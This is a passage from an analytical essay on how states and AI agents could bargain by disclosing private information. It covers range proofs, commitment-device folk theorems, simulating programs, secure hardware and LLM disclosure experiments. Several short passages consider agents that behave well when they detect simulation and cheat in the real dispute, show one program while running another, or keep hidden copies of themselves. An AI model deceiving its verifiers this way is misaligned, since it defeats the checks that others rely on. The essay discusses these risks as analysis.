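If those types prove that c is below 0.15, State 1's best demand from them falls to 0.525, which every type above 0.025 accepts. Types below 0.025 would still fight, but if they prove that c is below 0.025, State 1 demands 0.5 from them and nobody fights.

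| What State 2 proves about c | Share of types | State 1's demand | State 2's payoff | State 2's average payoff under secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.4 | 62.5% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.025 to 0.15 | 31.25% | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.4125 (war) |
| 0 to 0.025 | 6.25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4875 (war) |

State 1 now receives 0.602 on average, up from 0.556 under secrecy, and State 2 receives 0.398, up from 0.378. No type of State 2 loses. The types that used to fight gain most, because each can now disclose a range that also includes slightly weaker or tougher types. A State 2 with c = 0.1 gets 0.475, whereas war or exact disclosure would give it 0.4. The weakest types don't have to prove anything, since State 1 can take silence to mean that c is above 0.15.

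State 1 has little reason to demand more than 0.525 from the middle group. If it demanded 0.535, it would gain 0.01 from the 92% that accepted, or 0.0092 on average across the group. The other 8% would fight, and State 1 would lose 0.125 in each of those wars, or 0.01 on average across the group.

Disclosing ranges also changes the choice between a transparent and an opaque agent. When State 2 could prove only its exact cost, its designers never gained from transparency. With ranges, they gain 0.020 on average if the two states settle on the three ranges above, but still lose 0.078 if State 1 takes anything short of exact proof as a sign that c is as high as possible. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the designers should choose transparency only if they are at least 79% sure of the better one.

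### Why the best disclosure is partial

Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018), in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, prove that these results do not depend on evenly spread values. They consider an informed party that faces a final offer and can choose in advance what it will disclose. The party's best plan is always to withhold some information, because full disclosure would leave it no gain. This plan leads to a deal whenever a deal would benefit both sides.

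To see why, suppose a plan still left some buyers priced out. If these buyers sent a separate message, the seller would have no reason to change his price for everyone else, because these buyers were not buying at that price. But he would have to charge them less to sell them anything. Some buyers would gain and none would lose, so the original plan was not the best.

How much a party must reveal depends on how much both sides would gain from a deal. When the gain is small, the side making the offer risks little by asking for more, so the ranges have to be narrow. In the crisis model, three ranges are enough because peace always saves at least 0.1. In the buyer's market, the gain approaches zero as her value does, so the ranges never stop getting narrower. Glode and colleagues' method also implies that no other division into unbroken ranges would give State 2 more than 0.398 on average.

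They suggest that this could help explain why credit rating agencies publish coarse grades when the bond's issuer pays for the rating but offer finer scores when investors pay. The pattern fits the theory but is only suggestive evidence for it.

### What parties can gain by hiding in stranger groups

A party might also be able to prove that its type belongs to a set with gaps. Suppose a State 2 proves that c is either between 0.05 and 0.06 or between 0.30 and 0.305. A third of the types in this set are weak. If State 1 demands 0.55, all of them accept. If it demands 0.80, only the weak third accept, and State 1 averages about 0.53. It therefore demands 0.55. A State 2 with c = 0.3 gets 0.45 instead of 0.35 because State 1 can't distinguish it from the tougher types in the set.

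Ali, Kleiner and Zhang work out what is possible when a party can prove any such set. Their theorem relies on three assumptions. First, the disclosing party never strictly gains by revealing its type completely. Second, every possible proof is consistent with some type that nobody able to give that proof would want to be taken for. Third, types vary continuously, and payoffs are continuous enough that slightly different beliefs can lead to nearly the same offer. The crisis model meets all three assumptions.

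The theorem compares voluntary disclosure, where the party decides for itself what to prove, with disclosure by an ideal adviser who knows the party's type and commits in advance to a rule for what to tell the other side. Voluntary disclosure has equilibria whose average payoffs come arbitrarily close to any pair the adviser could achieve. The proof first replaces the adviser's rule with one that sorts types into finitely many groups and gives almost the same average payoffs. Each type then proves which group it belongs to, and the other side assumes the worst about anyone who proves anything else.

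In the crisis model, State 2's average payoff can therefore be anywhere from 0.3 to almost 0.444. At the top of that range, State 2 gets nearly all the savings from peace, and State 1 gets about what it had under secrecy. Likewise, the buyer's average gain could approach 1/4, compared with 1/6 from unbroken ranges.

The theorem also covers the earlier case of policy bargaining, where a proposer who knows the other side's ideal policy, θ, proposes 2θ. If the proposer knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its payoff is the policy itself, the vetoing party can use the same ranges as the buyer. When that party proves that θ is between 1/2 and 1, the proposer does best to propose 1. A party with θ = 0.8 then gets a policy only 0.2 from its ideal, whereas full disclosure would have led to a proposal of 1.6. Proof can sort types into more groups here than announcements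 alone, which allow at most two.

The theorem can fail when there are only a few types. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang give the example of a buyer whose value is either high or low, facing a seller who would charge the high price if he learned nothing. The buyer gains nothing in any equilibrium, because there are no intermediate types she could be grouped with. DiGiovanni and Clifton's territorial dispute has the same structure, since country 2 is either strong or weak, so partially disclosing its strength would not give it any of the surplus. With many types, each fairly unlikely, the theorem holds approximately.

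### Disclosure to competing sellers

A buyer with two possible sellers can gain from disclosure even if she must prove either everything about her preferences or nothing. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman consider two shops at opposite ends of a road. Suppose the road is two miles long, travel costs the buyer $100 a mile, and she must buy from one of the shops. She is equally likely to live anywhere along the road, and neither shop knows where she lives. Each shop then charges $200 above cost.

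A buyer who lives 0.2 miles from one shop pays $220 above cost, including travel. If she could prove her address, she would show it to the far shop and hide it from the near one. The far shop would see that it could win her only with a very low price, so it would sell at cost. The near shop would infer from her silence that she lived within half a mile, but it would have to compete with the far shop's price. Its best markup would be $100, which would bring her total down to $120.

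Buyers near the middle of the road gain by revealing their address to both shops. Averaged over all buyers, the total falls from $250 to $125. Every buyer strictly gains, so a small cost of disclosing would not stop them. State 2 faces only one opponent, so it needs to be able to prove some of its information without revealing all of it.

### Agreeing on which ranges to use

Even when State 2 can prove that c lies within a range, peace is only one possible outcome of the crisis model. Suppose State 1 always assumes the highest c consistent with the proof it receives. It would then respond to proof that c is below 0.15 by demanding 0.65, so tough types would gain nothing from offering that proof. Every type might then stay silent, leaving the chance of war at 0.375.

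Glode and colleagues argue that such an equilibrium is implausible. A State 2 with c = 0.1 could point out that State 1 is about to make a demand that State 2 will refuse. It could add that if State 1 responded sensibly to proof that c is below 0.15, all types from 0.025 to 0.15 would gain by providing it, and State 1 would gain too. If parties listen to such arguments, they rule out every equilibrium with avoidable conflict, as well as full disclosure.

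However, the argument does not determine how the states split the surplus. Suppose they instead used ranges of 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.4. State 1 would demand 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 respectively, and there would still be no war. But State 2 would average 0.375, slightly less than under secrecy, and a type with c = 0.4 would get 0.2 instead of 0.35. State 1 would average 0.625, so the states may disagree about which ranges to use.

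Ali, Lewis and Vasserman suggest that platforms or regulators could coordinate disclosure among consumers. An intermediary could also offer only certain certificates, so that a seller would have no reason to be suspicious of a buyer who didn't prove more. With many buyers, the intermediary could reveal even less. *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (2026) shows that a platform that commits to a disclosure rule can achieve any feasible split of the surplus with a public signal that, by itself, reveals nothing about any single buyer's value. Two states in a crisis can't conceal their values among those of many others, and they may not trust any intermediary.

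### When proof is costly or exposes a weak point

Even a tiny loss from disclosing can undo the three-range equilibrium. Suppose proving a range reduces State 2's payoff by 0.001. Before this reduction, a type just above 0.025 gets 0.475 from a deal, barely more than from war, so it would now rather fight than disclose. Once State 1 realises that types between 0.025 and 0.026 have dropped out of the middle group, it raises its demand to 0.526. The next toughest types then drop out, and so on until nobody discloses. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman reach the same conclusion for any buyer who faces a single seller.

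This collapse happens only if State 1 can adjust its demand by tiny amounts. Suppose it can demand only multiples of 0.05, perhaps because a border must follow one of a few rivers. Types between 0.051 and 0.15 can then prove their range and face a demand of 0.55, while types between 0.001 and 0.051 face a demand of 0.50. Every type in these groups gains at least enough to cover the cost of 0.001. Only types below 0.001 fight, so the chance of war is 0.25%.

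Reporting a range instead of an exact figure does not help State 2 if inspectors can verify its strength only by seeing a weak point that State 1 would then attack. Glode and colleagues also assume that the private information matters only to the deal at hand. State 2 therefore needs either a way to prove the range without revealing anything else or protection against how State 1 uses what it sees, such as the sealed inspections discussed in the next section.

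### Whether cryptography can prove a range about an AI

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (2019) describes a version in which a party commits to a secret number, which fixes the number without showing it, and then proves that the number lies within a stated range. State 2 could commit to c and prove that c was between 0.025 and 0.15.

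However, the proof covers only the number State 2 committed to. If its real cost of war were 0.3, it could commit to 0.1 and still produce a valid proof, so someone else has to vouch for the number. That is feasible for a customer's age or income, but nobody can certify what a war would cost a state.

Current designs for negotiating agents also rely on users to report their limits truthfully. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, describe agents that first check whether a buyer's and a seller's limits overlap, without revealing either. Each offer then comes with a proof that it falls within the agent's limits, and secure hardware confirms that both sides are running approved code. The overlap check takes about 0.12 seconds on a fast device and each proof about 0.08 seconds, so speed isn't a major obstacle. But users type in the limits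 themselves, and nothing stops them from entering false ones.

Xie (2026) makes a similar distinction in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* between proving that an agent followed a rule and proving what a good is worth. Suppose a seller's agent must leave the buyer 20% of the good's value, and the buyer's agent insists on 20%. If the seller's agent estimates the value at $100 and the buyer's agent estimates it at $90, the seller's agent asks for $80 and the buyer's agent will pay at most $72. They fail to trade even though each can prove that it followed its rule.

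A valid range proof can also be useless if the agent reveals the exact figure another way. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) warns that a shopping agent's ordinary conversation can reveal what its user would pay, because what it says depends on how the user described themselves. In simulated negotiations, *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* reports that prediction programs could infer an agent's secret budget from its offers about 82% of the time, to within 5% of the normalised scale. Randomising the offers cut this to between 33% and 40%, but lowered the share of successful negotiations from 97% to 90%. The programs had trained on the agent's old, predictable offers, so programs that adapted to the randomised offers might do better. This problem does not arise in the crisis model, where State 2 only accepts or refuses a single demand.

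Proving a range for an AI agent's own preferences is harder still. An AI built on a neural network may not store its limit as a number it could commit to. State 2 might instead commit to the agent's entire program and prove how it responds to particular demands. If the agent would refuse a demand of 0.65 and accept one of 0.525, then c is between 0.025 and 0.15, provided the agent refuses only when war is better for State 2. A proof of just these two responses need not reveal the program or any weak point in it.

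But the proof would not show why the agent refuses 0.65. A State 2 with c = 0.3 could build an agent that refuses 0.65 however damaging war would be, and its proof would look the same. State 2 would then have proved a commitment rather than its true limit, and weak states would have an incentive to imitate tough ones. To rule this out, State 1 would need evidence of how the agent got its threshold, such as a verified record of its training, which could reveal much more than a range would.

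## Disclosure on condition that the other side will not exploit it

In the territorial dispute, country 2 keeps inspectors out because country 1's promise to leave the weak point alone would not be binding. DiGiovanni and Clifton ask what the two sides could achieve if each could make such a promise binding and disclose only to an opponent that had made one.

### Devices that disclose only to each other

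In the model, each party learns its own type and then submits a commitment device, such as a computer program, that determines whether the party proves its type and what it does in the dispute. The parties submit their devices at the same time and cannot change them afterwards, but each device can respond to the other party's device.

Parties i and j have types t_i and t_j and are supposed to submit devices d_i and d_j. The agreed deal, μ(t_i, t_j), can depend on both types. Party i's device also contains a punishment, τ_i(t_i), in case j submits a device other than d_j.

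| Device that j submits | What i's device discloses | What i's device does |
|---|---|---|
| d_j | t_i | Its part of μ(t_i, t_j) |
| Any other device | Nothing | τ_i(t_i) |

A rule such as "I will disclose if you will" could be circular, with each device waiting for the other. These devices avoid that by checking which device the other party has submitted, so they don't have to predict what it will do. Moshe Tennenholtz used the same method in 2004 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own.

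### The folk theorem

In game theory, a "folk theorem" is a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove one for their game. The parties' payoffs can arise in an equilibrium if and only if those payoffs are feasible and interim individually rational.

Payoffs are feasible if some deal produces them. If x_j(t_j) is the average payoff of party j when its type is t_j, there must be a deal μ for which

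x_j(t_j) = E[u_j(t_i, t_j, μ(t_i, t_j)) | t_j].

Here u_j is j's payoff, and E[… | t_j] is the average over i's possible types, given what j knows. The deal can include a lottery.

"Interim" refers to the stage at which each party knows its own type but not the other's. Payoffs are interim individually rational if, at that stage, each party expects at least as much from the deal as it could get while the other side punished it. For party j, there must be a punishment τ_i for which every type t_j satisfies

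x_j(t_j) ≥ max over a of E[u_j(t_i, t_j, a, τ_i(t_i)) | t_j],

where a is any action j might take. The punishment can depend on i's type but not on j's, because a party that rejects the arrangement may not have disclosed its type. The same punishment must therefore deter every type of j. Party j must also choose its action without knowing t_i, so i's device discloses nothing when it punishes.

To prove that such payoffs can arise in equilibrium, suppose both parties submit the agreed devices. Each device recognises the other and discloses, which gives both parties the information they need to carry out μ, and a party j of type t_j gets x_j(t_j). Now suppose j submits a different device. Party i's device then discloses nothing and plays τ_i. Any play by j's new device amounts to some action a against τ_i, chosen without knowledge of t_i. By the inequality, this earns j no more than x_j(t_j),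 so j has no reason to switch. The same argument applies to i.

Conversely, every equilibrium satisfies the inequality. If one violated it for party j, some type of j could do better by ignoring the deal and taking its best action against whatever i's device was doing. That contradicts the assumption that nobody could gain by switching.

### How the weak-point war ends

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution to the territorial dispute, country 2 admits inspectors only if country 1's device is bound to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning a war and not to exploit the weak point. With the earlier numbers, a strong country 2 gets 0.6 and a weak one gets 0.3. This splits the surplus evenly, because war would do equal damage to both sides. The table compares this deal with the outcome without disclosure and with two other deals that the theorem allows.

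| Outcome | Country 1's average | Strong country 2 | Weak country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.65 | 0.50 (war) | 0.20 |
| DiGiovanni and Clifton's deal | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Deal that leaves country 2 its war payoff | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Deal that leaves country 1 its war payoff | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Neither country gains by backing out of the deal. If country 1 submits a device that would inspect and then strike, country 2's device keeps the inspectors out and refuses every offer, so country 1 gets an average payoff of 0.51 from war. If country 2 refuses to take part, it gets its war payoff of 0.5 or 0.2.

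A weak country 2 would gain by passing for a strong one, since it would get 0.6 instead of 0.3. In an earlier folk theorem by Françoise Forges, parties could make conditional commitments but could not prove their types, so a deal had to be incentive compatible, meaning that no type could gain by claiming to be another. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this requirement because country 1's offer depends on what the inspectors find, and a weak country 2 can refuse the inspection but cannot fake its result.

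Commitments without proof would not end this war unless country 1 also threatened to strike blindly at the weak point. A strong country 2 would hold out for at least 0.5, and a weak one could do the same. Country 1 would have to give either type 0.5 and keep 0.5, which is less than the 0.51 it expects from fighting. In the crisis model, by contrast, commitment alone is enough. State 2's device could refuse any demand above 0.5, and State 1 would then demand 0.5, which every type accepts.

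Conditional disclosure can also help parties that have no weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss a contest in which both sides pay, whoever wins. Suppose two companies lobby for a licence, and the bigger spender gets it. Each company's value for the licence is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and only that company knows it. In one equilibrium, neither reveals its value, and companies that value the licence at $800,000 and $600,000 spend $320,000 and $180,000. If their devices disclosed to each other and let the company with the higher value win for a token sum, they would save nearly all of this $500,000. Before learning its rival's value, each company would expect to gain about twice as much as it would without disclosure. Here too, the companies must prove their values, since the one with the lower value would otherwise exaggerate.

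### Programs that simulate each other

A device that recognises only one partner is fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two programs of this kind will not cooperate if one is written slightly differently from the other. They prefer programs that simulate their opponent, because these treat opponents that behave alike in the same way.

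Simulation again creates the risk of an endless loop, because if program A runs program B to see what B does, B may run A, which runs B again. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. If ε is 1%, a chain of such simulations lasts 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without running its opponent, the one before it copies that move, and so on back to the first. An opponent that always defects can exploit the program only 1% of the time.

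DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this idea to private information. Their program simulates the other program to check whether it discloses and whether it keeps to the deal. Each check can start two more, so the simulations multiply. The program also cannot carry out its part of the deal without the other side's type. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore give all the programs a shared random signal, a number between 0 and 1 for each level of simulation. When the number is below ε, programs at that level disclose unconditionally and carry out the deal if the other side has disclosed. All the simulations end once the number is below ε at two levels in a row.

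The programs must be unable to detect which level they are on, because a program that detected it was in a simulation could behave well there and cheat in the real dispute.

The unconditional steps leave a small opening for cheats. The program is sure to punish a cheat if neither of the first two levels is unconditional, which has probability (1 − ε)². If u is the highest payoff available to anyone, a party can gain at most

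δ = u × [(1 − ε)⁻² − 1]

by submitting a different program. With u = 1 and ε = 0.01, δ is about 0.02. Lowering ε to 0.001 cuts it to 0.002 but makes the simulations far longer. Two unconditional levels in a row take about 10,000 levels to appear when ε is 0.01, and about a million when it is 0.001. If the number of checks doubled at each level, no computer could run them all separately, so a practical version would have to store answers and reuse them.

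The bound also applies only to the cheat's gain. The victim may lose much more, because the program sometimes discloses even to an opponent it then punishes. A country that could lose everything if its weak point were exposed might not accept a 1% chance of revealing it to a cheat.

Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely on simulation need shared randomness to achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's original folk theorem. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that parties without a trusted source of randomness could all use the same natural one.

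Another approach is to look for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues study a program that defects unless it finds such a proof within a length limit. Two copies of the program cooperate if the limit is high enough, although each seems to need the other to go first. A computer has checked the proofs of these results. But Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible in practice to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas anyone with a copy can run it.

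### Copies in a sealed box

DiGiovanni and Clifton mention that an agent could share its program without exposing the secrets in it by keeping its strategy and its private information in separate modules and showing only the strategy module. This may not be possible for a neural network that mixes the two.

They also suggest that AI agents put copies of themselves in a secure box. Inside it, the copies read each other's full code and work out what each device would disclose and do. The copies report only these results to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other side's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

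In the territorial dispute, the copies could establish that country 2 is strong and report only that, along with the agreed split. Country 1 would never learn where the weak point is, so it would not need to promise to leave it alone. It would still learn country 2's strength, and therefore its limit. No box can prevent this if the deal depends on the limit, because country 1 can infer the limit from the share it has to give up. Both devices must therefore be bound to the deal before the result comes out.

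Both sides have to trust the box and trust that the copies match the agents that will carry out the deal. Nobody has built such a system for AI agents in a dispute, but several existing technologies could provide parts of it.

### Computing on secrets without sharing them

Secure multi-party computation lets parties calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to anyone. In a simplified example, State 2 splits its cost of war, 0.30, into two random-looking numbers, 0.82 and −0.52, and sends one to each of two computers. State 1 splits its cost of 0.10 into 0.45 and −0.35. The computers add what they received and get 1.27 and −0.87. These add up to 0.40, the surplus from peace, although neither computer has seen either state's cost. (State 1 can still subtract its own 0.10 and learn that State 2's cost is 0.30, so the choice of what to calculate matters as much as the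 cryptography.)

The two computers could recover both secrets by pooling what they received, so the states must trust them not to collude. The method also keeps a false input as secret as a true one, so State 2 could enter 0.05 instead of 0.30, much as it could commit to a false number in a range proof. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite existing software that runs machine-learning models this way, but it falls far short of letting two AI agents inspect each other's full code.

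Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, raise a different objection to proving selected facts while hiding the rest. A buyer may not know what else to ask. He might see proof that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, pay for what he takes to be a forklift, and receive an elephant. Some facts are also valuable in themselves, so proving them gives that value away. During the Second World War, proof that a nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes even without any details. Stephenson and colleagues therefore prefer to let the buyer's agent examine everything in a place from which it cannot take anything out.

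### Hardware that forgets

Stephenson and colleagues propose doing this in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip meant to shield a program and its data even from the computer's owner. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running.

Their example is an inventor who needs an investor. If she explains the invention, the investor can use it without paying, but if she doesn't, he has no reason to pay. Suppose the invention is worth $1 million with his backing and $400,000 without it. In their model, without the protected hardware, she keeps the invention to herself and makes $400,000. With the hardware, her agent shows the invention to his agent, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes everything. An even split of the $600,000 surplus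 gives her $700,000 and him $300,000, so both gain from full disclosure.

The hardware can fail, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several providers, k of which would have to collude to steal it. If each provider's breach has a chance p of being discovered, and discovery costs each colluder a penalty C, theft does not pay as long as the secret is worth less than

k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^k]/(1 − p)^k.

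With three providers and a penalty of $10 million each, this protects a secret worth up to $210 million if p is 50%, but only about $11 million if p is 10%. That may be enough for many inventions, but a state's weak point could be worth more to an enemy than any penalty a chip maker or cloud company could pay.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) applies the same idea to war, using a hypothetical pill that erases chosen memories. Each country sends a general to inspect the other's bases. The generals negotiate using what they have seen, then take the pill so that neither can use the information in an attack. Copies of an AI agent running in protected hardware could similarly negotiate using sensitive information and then forget it.

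Forgetting can even benefit the party that would otherwise exploit the information. In an example that Schlegel and Sun take from Wei Dai, a customer visits a shop on two days. The most she would pay is the same on both days and is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. If the shop remembers her, it charges $0.30 on the first day. On the second day, it charges $0.60 if she bought on the first and $0.30 if she did not. She foresees this and buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least $0.60 to her, so the shop earns $0.45 on average. If the shop visibly forgets her, it charges $0.50 on both days and earns $0.50 on average. The customer's average gain falls from $0.325 to $0.25, so forgetting does not always help the party whose limit was at risk.

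Trusted execution environments, unlike the sealed box, are already on sale. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which this protection slowed language models on NVIDIA chips by no more than 7%. They also list successful attacks, including some that infer secrets from a program's timing or its pattern of memory use. Users must trust the chip's design, its maker and whoever has physical access to it.

The agents must also respond sensibly to the protection. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to act for an inventor and reply to an investor's agent under four conditions. In two, the model learned only whether it was in a protected environment, and in the other two it could also check an attestation. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed). The table shows the average scores for all ten models and for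 two of them.

| What the inventor's agent learned | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Protected, with no way to check | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Protected, and the check passed | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Protected, but the check failed | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed than when they had no way to check. When it passed, seven revealed more and three revealed less. The average disclosure of 0.47 is far below the full disclosure that Stephenson and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds. An unsupported claim of protection also raised disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest investor could learn more by lying about the hardware.

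Bottazzi and Park only simulated the secure hardware, to save time and money. They do not yet know how to score replies in a real protected environment, which would hide the replies from outsiders. In their earlier trial, models negotiating under the same kind of protection in the strategy game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances than without it. Newer models may make better use of such protection, but these results suggest that secure hardware alone will not persuade agents to disclose.

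### An AI that hears both sides

A simpler arrangement is to give both sides' secrets to a third party. *Redesigning Disclosure Norms for AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations* (Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion, 2026), an unpublished proposal for changing legal rules, describes an AI intermediary that takes private information from two companies and drafts a contract for them. The companies would reveal some facts only to the AI, some to each other once the contract took effect, and some to each other in advance, as they do now. Nobody has built this system. The closest evidence is Erdogan and colleagues' experiment, in which an AI mediator that knew both traders' exact values came close to the largest possible total gain.

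In that experiment, the researchers gave the mediator the true values. Real companies would report their own values and would have a reason to lie. Suppose an intermediary in the crisis model splits the surplus evenly based on the cost of war that State 2 reports. A State 2 with c = 0.3 gets 0.40 if it tells the truth and 0.55 if it claims war would cost it nothing. If the intermediary cannot check these reports, the parties will lie about their values instead of hiding them. Both sides must also trust whoever runs the intermediary not to leak their secrets or favour the other side.

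### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent may show one program and act on another. An attestation can address this by proving which program is running inside protected hardware. If the deal is a payment for an invention, the same hardware can hold and exchange both, so what happens outside it hardly matters. In a war, however, the hardware might prove that country 1's negotiating program contains a commitment not to strike, but the program may not control the army that would carry out the strike.

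Clifton suggests that AGIs could bind themselves to a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. The successor would need control of the army, and each side would need proof that the other had handed over everything and kept no hidden copy of itself. More capable agents may be better both at checking this proof and at faking it.

### Whether separately built agents could understand each other

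*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that asking agents to reveal their source code may be impractical, and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways. DiGiovanni and Clifton share the second worry, because an agent's commitments may be spread across the parameters of a neural network, and another developer's agent may not be able to find them unless the developers coordinated in advance.

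Simulation reduces the problem, because an agent that runs its opponent needs to understand only what the opponent does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also proposes a solution, which is to have language models interpret an opponent's code approximately instead of proving anything about it. This should work with many more kinds of program, but a mistaken reading could lead an agent to disclose its reservation value to an opponent that is not bound to refrain from exploiting it. An opponent could also write its code to encourage that mistake.

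Agents may not need to understand each other completely to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues model programs that get only partial information about their opponents, and find in experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma that more information leads to more cooperation. But those programs have no private information to protect, so the experiments do not show how much an agent must know about its opponent before it can safely disclose its own private information.

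### Which deal to condition on

The folk theorem allows many peaceful deals in the territorial dispute, and the two countries prefer different ones. Country 1 averages 0.65 without disclosure but only 0.61 under DiGiovanni and Clifton's deal. It accepts that deal in equilibrium only because country 2's device would otherwise reject every offer and fight. For country 1 to do at least as well as it would without disclosure, country 2 can get at most 0.06 more than its war payoff, out of a surplus of 0.2.

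The devices can recreate the problem of incompatible commitments. Suppose country 1 submits a device that accepts only the deal worth 0.71 to it, while country 2's device accepts only an even split. Neither device recognises the other, so both punish and the countries go to war. Without the devices, the probability of war would have been 0.3, because only a strong country 2 would have fought. With them, a weak country 2 fights as well, so war is certain.

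DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise this danger and suggest that agents either coordinate on a deal in advance or accept any of several fair ones. Clifton proposes layers of commitments, so that if the first ones clash, the agents bargain for another round instead of fighting. Safe Pareto improvements could also make a clash less destructive. But agents can disagree about the next round or about what counts as fair.

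Protected hardware does not determine how the two sides divide the surplus either. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents inside the hardware split the surplus evenly, but they note that an investor might gain by giving his agent a tight budget, so that it cannot pay more however good the invention is. They suggest that the inventor's agent could respond by offering only part of the invention, or that both sides could inspect the budget first.

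### Whether agents would reach a peaceful equilibrium

The theorem does not support Clifton's claim that agents would fail to disclose conditionally only if they were unable to, because it applies to wasteful outcomes as well as efficient ones. The outcome without disclosure, in which a strong country 2 goes to war, is feasible and gives each side at least what it could get under punishment, so it is also an equilibrium of the game with devices. If each country expects the other to submit a device that leads to this outcome, neither can gain by submitting a different device.

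Clifton thinks rational agents are unlikely to settle on a wasteful equilibrium when a better one is available. If both sides can talk beforehand, they have good reason to look for a deal they both prefer to war. He worries more that they will guess wrongly about each other's commitments and end up in no equilibrium at all, as when the two devices above are committed to different deals.

He also warns that partial progress could make conflict worse. Perfect commitment and disclosure might remove the causes of war that come from private information and broken promises, but a small improvement in agents' ability to commit could encourage them to make more threats. An agent might learn to bind itself to a threat long before it can prove that it will not exploit what an opponent discloses.
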